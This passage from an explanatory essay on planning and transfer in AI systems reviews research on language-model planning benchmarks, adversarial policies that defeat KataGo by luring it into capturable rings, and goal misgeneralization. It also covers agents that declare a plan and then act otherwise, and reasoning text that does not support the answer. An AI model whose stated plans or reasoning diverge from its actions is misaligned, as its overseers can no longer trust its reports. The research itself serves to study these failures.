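Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, each *θ* is one of the model's abilities, and each *b* is the difficulty of the question for that ability. The function *σ* turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly, and raising the first factor to 1 would increase that only to 20%.

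Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for keeping the records a search needs, which are lists of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could work with the files, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

### Stacking blocks under other names

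Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block or put another on it only if nothing is on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes the puzzle in a set of planning tests for language models. In one example, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to put orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and put orange on red. The plan works, but moving red was unnecessary.

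A model could produce this kind of plan by following a general rule: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The rule always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives, like following the wall in a maze without loops. So if a test accepts any valid plan, even a perfect score in Blocksworld doesn't establish that a model searches.

To find out how much models relied on familiar words, the researchers disguised the puzzle. In one version, picking up a block became "attack", and a block on top of another "craved" it. The rules stayed the same, so a classical planner, a program that searches for plans from a formal description, is unaffected. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these scores on 600 problems with three to five blocks, without a worked example in the prompt:

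| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, had already concluded from similar results that language models retrieve approximate plans instead of making them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues added that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning in a principled way. They recommended using models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

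The older models failed almost completely on the disguised puzzle, and GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised terms back. These results are good evidence that those models depended on familiar wording. A fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence of retrieval, since people would also find the disguised puzzle harder. The argument about time applies to a single token, whereas a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem.

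The last model in the table, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early reasoning model. It still solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems unsolvable, it recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

Later models did far better on harder tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems from eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. They made the disguised version by replacing all the names with random strings.

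| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random strings. But it lost only seven problems across those four, the same number as across the four it never recognised. Remembering a named puzzle therefore can't explain most of its success, and the old claim that language models can't produce valid plans on their own is no longer true.

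The models may still rely largely on general routines. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed the rule of putting every block on the table first. The models did best on puzzles with repetitive actions, and three of them solved all 45 problems of one such kind. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the classical planner solved 22. Newer models also have weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra averaged 50% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning.

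### Whether the answer depends on the text

A correct plan can follow reasoning that makes no sense. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 × 30 squares. Before giving a route, each model had to write a log of the search algorithm A\*. For each square *n*, A\* adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the distance left:

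*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

A* search first explores the square with the lowest total, which is the number of steps from the start plus the number of columns and rows left to the goal. A square 12 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 5 rows away, scores 12 + 8 = 20. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every line of the search log.

Models trained on correct logs often wrote invalid ones and still gave a correct route. The researchers then trained other models on logs that each described a different maze from the one in the problem. These models did about as well overall, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training with reinforcement learning made the routes more accurate but did not do the same for the logs. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such text may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever it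 means to a human reader.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) got a different result from experiments on an agent in *Computation, Not Memory*. They had two models from Alibaba's Qwen family tidy a small file system by moving unlocked files and leaving locked ones alone. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off. The agent had to work out the lock's current state from the history, which always remained in the prompt.

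When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, at most 2.3% did, even if the experimenters deleted the reasoning from earlier steps. In a separate test on saved histories, replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots eliminated the benefit. Reasoning written for a different history didn't help either.

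The most direct test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When the experimenters gave it the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, even though the prompt still indicated that the file was locked.

However, changing only the statements about locks in the model's own reasoning altered its move in just one pair. The model apparently followed the written conclusion and plan without working them out again from the stated facts. Swapping the reasoning affected the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, in much the same way when the lock had never changed, but had little effect after a lock had been switched.

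These findings are compatible with the maze results. Training on logs of other mazes would not teach a model to use a log as information about its current maze. The Qwen models learned from ordinary language, in which a conclusion is usually related to the text that follows it. So a text can guide one model and not another, and researchers have to test this separately for each model and kind of task.

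### Long tasks and plans that agents don't follow

A written plan can go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a switch that locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it did no fresh reasoning. It still did so in 21 cases when it reasoned again, often because it had lost track of several earlier switches. Labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence roughly halved these errors.

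This matters most in long tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a *harness*, a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools, returns the results and manages stored information. A task lasting hours or days takes many rounds of this loop, and a plan written at the start may have less influence as the record fills with files and error messages.

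*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four different models. The standard instructions gave the agent a four-stage plan for fixing a software bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate for all four models, and removing it lowered the rate.

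The agents didn't always follow the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the second stage on easy problems. When the researchers moved that stage after the code change, Devstral-small, a model specialised in programming, still wrote the test before changing the code. With no plan, it went through much the same stages as before. These look like habits from training, which the written plan only partly overrides.

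A plan can also influence a model that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four models, yet its success rate fell sharply without the plan. On some problems, following the plan did harm, because the agent wrote a faulty test and kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug.

Here the researchers supplied the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses the term "plan declaration–execution gap" for cases where an agent declares its own plan and then does something else. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) looks for a plan's influence in a model's activations by replaying the same run with and without the plan in its history. But removing the plan also shortens the history, and later text may repeat parts of the plan, so a difference in activations can't be attributed to the plan's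 content alone.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that adding planning instructions or a more elaborate harness gives an agent planning competence. Its interactive test is strict, since one impossible action ends the attempt. The finding is consistent with the high scores that Corrêa and colleagues reported, because those came from models working without tools.

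### False first steps

A model's own text may also change what it is prepared to write next. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model's early plans are unreliable because a prompt written by a person is slightly unlike the text the model itself produces. They express the idea with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*s* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*) × *P*(*s*)

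Here *s* is a possible continuation and *I* is the text so far. At the start, the prompt leaves the model uncertain, so its general expectations, *P*(*s*), strongly influence the plan. As the model writes more, the text narrows the possibilities and the plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for.

In one test, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters guessed the heights of randomly chosen British adults, 60 in a row, from 69 different starting values. Researchers then fitted a simple formula to predict later guesses from the models' activations. The predictions were generally much worse for guesses further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead, or nearly three guesses, improved as the sequence went on. Late in the sequence, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and nearly all of it in the other's.

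This fits a plan that becomes firmer, but a simpler explanation is possible. The models always wrote the most probable token, so their guesses may have settled into a regular pattern that was easy to predict. The researchers also didn't change the activations to see whether that would change the later guesses.

In a second experiment, the models were given 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and asked to continue the series. When the average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B produced averaged −1.9. When it continued a series of 64 numbers that it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. But when the true average was 30 or −30, continuing its own series moved its first number further from the true average, and the other model showed no significant difference in any condition. The evidence that a model's own text corrects its first steps is therefore mixed. Yan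 and colleagues also caution that ordinary prose may not behave like lists of numbers.

### One transcript and the three requirements

Kambhampati and colleagues print part of R1's working on a disguised Blocksworld problem, in which the model had to make block c "crave" block a. In ordinary terms, block d was on c, and the goal was to put c on a. Towards the end, the working goes through these steps:

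1. It lists four actions: take d off c, put d down, pick up c, and put c on a.
2. It records the effects of the actions. After the third, the hand is holding c.
3. It checks the fourth action, which requires that c is in the hand and that nothing is on a. Both are true, so c can go on a.
4. It continues with "But wait" and checks again that a is still clear. The third action affected only c and the hand, so the plan stands.
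5. It gives the four actions as its plan.

The text meets the first of Bush and colleagues' requirements because it contains a sequence of future actions. The network may have held part of that sequence in its activations before writing it, but we can't tell from the transcript.

Only the network and the text together can meet the second requirement, evaluation by predicted consequences. The text alone is just a list of statements. The network computes what each action changes, and the text records the result for use at the next action, so the network doesn't have to keep track of all four changes internally.

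The check must also be able to detect an error. The check after "But wait" repeats one the model has just made, and R1 may have learned to write such phrases because they often came before correct answers. An experimenter could edit the model's written reasoning so that another block sits on block a, and see whether the model then rejects the fourth action or clears block a first.

The third requirement is that the plan influences behaviour, so the network has to use the written plan when it produces the answer. R1's answer matches its plan, but the maze experiments show that a model can give a correct answer after working that doesn't support it. Replacing R1's working with a plan for a different goal would test whether it uses the plan. If R1 then gave the actions for that goal, its written plan would be guiding its answer. Qwen3-8B did something similar when it acted on reasoning written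 for another history.

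## How well learned competence carries over to new settings

*Transfer* is how well competence gained in one setting holds up in another. The maze robots fail to transfer in three ways, and trained networks fail in all three as well. The wall follower's skill fails in a maze with a loop. The arrow follower keeps its skill when the exit moves, but goes to the old exit. The map searcher relies on a wrong world model when its map is out of date.

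### A ring of stones that Go programs misjudge

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19×19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player and, like the full Leela program in chess, combine a neural network with a tree search.

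In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It made only legal moves, and it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. It first succeeded by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this and trained the adversary again.

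The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

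Large rings of stones are probably rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so its network has had little training in evaluating them. An ordinary game doesn't reveal this weakness, because KataGo plays superbly in nearly every position its training prepared it for.

### Defences against the Go attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

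Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's practice on prepared positions, which by then included many more examples. The second was nine rounds in which the program and an adversary trained to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can link distant points directly. KataGo's lead developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups.

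The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often these adversaries won when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice on prepared positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three of these adversaries captured rings, but they varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human player. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what rings have in common. Since the transformer had the same weakness, convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program never meets an opponent that plays differently from itself.

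Another attack doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network's input shows which moves this rule forbids, but the rule very rarely affects the best move, so training does little to make the network use that information. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

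Networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not test the new network against an adversary trained to beat it. Each of Tseng and colleagues' defences failed against new adversaries. The KataGo project switched its training to transformer networks in August and September 2026. This may have made the program stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it removed the weakness.

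### Running past the coin

In the Go games, KataGo played badly once the ring appeared. An agent can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it to reach the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin.

During training, the layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers then put the coin at random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

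The reward correctly described what the researchers wanted. But in training, an agent that ran to the end collected as much reward as one that looked for the coin, and running right was probably easier to learn. Turner described the same problem with the red object. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*. "Goal" here means whatever the behaviour seems to serve, and they say their work doesn't show that the agent is a learned optimizer. A rule such as "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" could produce the same behaviour.

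To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through. But the part of the network that estimated values during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin's visibility made no clear difference to them. The network's actions therefore favoured moving right, while its value estimates favoured being near the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

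A second experiment used a game similar to the key game Barnett had described. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

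Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish misdirected skill from lost skill using Orseau's method for estimating whether a system is an agent or just a device. In a small grid world, they moved the target and applied the method to an efficient path to its old position. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that this path came from an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was only 7%. Like MacDermott and colleagues' score, the method can't show whether the agent planned its path.

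### How much variety training needs

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar improvement in agents that trained with coins at various positions in only the last fifth of a level. These agents could later find coins anywhere in the level.

Later work found that a few varied levels aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in 10 of 1,000 mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner still finds it in the other 990, so its average reward is at most 1% below the best possible. If training stops improving the mouse's policy once its reward is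 within 1% of the best, the mouse may never learn to look for the cheese. With ordinary training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes before the mouse learned to look for it. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed choosing training levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward on that level:

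regret(level) = best possible reward − agent's reward

A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner has no regret in the 990 ordinary mazes. In the other ten, its regret equals the reward for the cheese. A program that selects mazes with high regret will therefore make the mouse practise on those ten much more often. The researchers proved that an agent which minimises its largest possible regret can't ignore the cheese in this way.

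In practice, their methods usually worked when about 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with far fewer. The most reliable method, which also made small random changes to the selected levels, performed well in every game tested, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. But it used a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly, and such a program would rarely be available outside simple games. When the method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The researchers also assumed that the reward would be correct in the unusual levels.

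### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A network can perform its task well even if its world model is wrong in ways its training never tested. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. When given a start and a destination, the networks produced routes that were nearly all possible on the real streets.

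The researchers then introduced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns and letting it continue from there. When they replaced 1% of the turns, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys correctly. They also reconstructed the street map implied by its directions and found streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

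Another of their tests, which needs no map, compares the continuations a network accepts after two routes to the same junction. The legal turns from there on are the same, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either route. The networks often failed this test.

Networks trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes. A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so directions from those trips contain little information about how to do so. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent's tasks determine what it must represent.

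*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes harsher tests for networks that have learned a board game from lists of moves. In one, a version of Vafa and colleagues' detours, an attacker always plays the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. An unexpected move may not cause the network to make an error, so another attacker looks for errors directly. For each of its legal moves, it checks the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move for which that probability is highest. If that probability is 1% after one move and 20% after another, the attacker plays the second.

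In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used a different kind of test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their orbits very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of forces and used a program to look for a formula that matched its new predictions. If the network had already been using Newton's law, it should have learned to predict forces easily. But the program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense.

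A network doesn't need to represent forces to predict an orbit. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that has learned the shapes of orbits and how planets move along them can predict positions accurately, but it has no general way to calculate a force. The test shows that predicting orbits accurately did not give the network a law it could readily use for a related task. The network may still have contained information about forces that the extra training failed to bring out.

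### Whether planners transfer better

Planning can help competence carry over to new settings. The robot with a map and a list of foods adapted immediately when the foods were swapped, and the Sokoban network solved a 40×40 board after researchers strengthened some of its weights.

But KataGo's tree search is planning too, and it doesn't protect the program from the ring attack. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network rates a ring as safe when it can be captured, the search will make the same mistake until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

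A planner with an accurate world model can also fail. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied robot planners that used networks trained on video. Each planner had a fixed network that turned camera images into lists of numbers and a second network that predicted how those numbers would change after each action. The planner predicted the results of several action sequences and favoured the one whose result came closest to an image of the target.

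The researchers first tested whether the planner could recognise good actions. At points in an expert's demonstration, they gave it the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives. They counted the planner as reliable if it ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives on average. When it imagined five steps, it was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the network that processed the images. The tasks, such as opening a drawer, took the expert 16 to 53 steps. Making the prediction network up to 81 times larger did not extend this range.

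They then let the best planner control a simulated robot arm in 16 tasks.

| How the robot planned | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imagination only, five steps at a time | 23% |
| Imagination only, thirty steps at a time | 36% |
| New camera image after every step, five steps imagined | 30% |
| New camera image after every step, thirty steps imagined | 52% |
| New camera image after every step, five steps imagined, expert's subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

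In the first two rows, the robot saw only the opening image and then worked from its own predictions, so errors could build up. But these errors were not the main reason it had trouble with distant targets. When the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, replaced the prediction network, success with five imagined steps still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away.

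The problem was how the planner scored its options. A gripper may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it, so the best first steps may score worse than useless ones. The robot with the compass needle got stuck in dead ends for the same reason. Imagining thirty steps helped because that was often far enough to reach the point where the detour improved the score. The expert's subgoals helped even more, but a robot in a new setting would have no expert demonstration to take them from.

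Other systems with built-in world models may hardly depend on them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even when their predictions were already inaccurate a few steps ahead.

To find out how TD-MPC2 did this, the researchers removed the parts that had learned rewards, values and actions, and planned with its world model alone. The system did about as well as before if it had learned from exact positions and speeds, but its rewards on the pole task fell sharply if it had learned from camera images. In that case, its learned values and actions had been making up for a poor world model. A system built to plan can therefore owe much of its success to cached responses, and may adapt to changes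 no better than a model-free agent.

Alrasheed and colleagues also combined cached responses with planning. At each step, a trained policy suggested eight action sequences, and the researchers used the world model and subgoals from an expert to choose among them. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar ones. With new kinds of object or movement, the policy failed almost every time, with or without the world model, so planning improved transfer only when the policy could suggest a workable sequence.

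### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

People can easily deal with the ring in Go, but it is rare in KataGo's training. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* predicts a similar pattern for language models, in which rarity matters more than it does for people and difficulty matters less. The theory assumes that language models have more training data than people but generalise less well from it.

The essay's main example is "chmess", a version of chess with changed rules. An early experiment with a similar change supports the theory. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal. It did much worse when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, although the pieces moved as usual. But later models depend less on familiar forms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved nearly as many planning problems when random strings replaced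 all the names. Renaming leaves a problem's structure unchanged, though, so a model might still recognise it. A game with new rules would be a harder test.

Recent mathematical proofs by AI systems seem to count more directly against the theory. These systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and no training data could have contained those proofs. They would refute the theory if it claimed that a model can succeed only at tasks it has seen before.

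But under the theory, a model can still succeed at a rare task if it can divide the task into common ones. The essay's example is multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. Hardly anyone has asked for both together, but each part is familiar. A new proof might likewise combine known methods in an order that nobody had tried. Finding the right combination among a vast number of possibilities would still be a considerable achievement, and could involve planning. If we count that search as looking things up, the theory no longer explains much about how the model works.

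The essay uses the same idea to explain why models fail more often at long tasks: a task with more parts is more likely to include a rare one. If each part has a 5% chance of being too unfamiliar for the model to handle, the model would complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of tasks with ten parts, but only about 8% of tasks with fifty. A model that made random mistakes in 5% of all parts, familiar or not, would complete the same shares of tasks. So models' worse performance on longer tasks doesn't support the theory over simpler explanations.

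The essay has no data of its own and gives no way to measure whether two tasks are "sufficiently similar". Without such a measure, a defender of the theory could explain any result afterwards, by pointing to familiar parts of the task if the model succeeded or to an unfamiliar part if it failed. A fair test would require rating tasks for rarity and difficulty in advance, perhaps by searching the training data for similar tasks and timing people who attempt them. It would then compare common but difficult tasks with rare but easy ones. The theory predicts that models will do better on the common, difficult tasks and people on the rare, easy ones.
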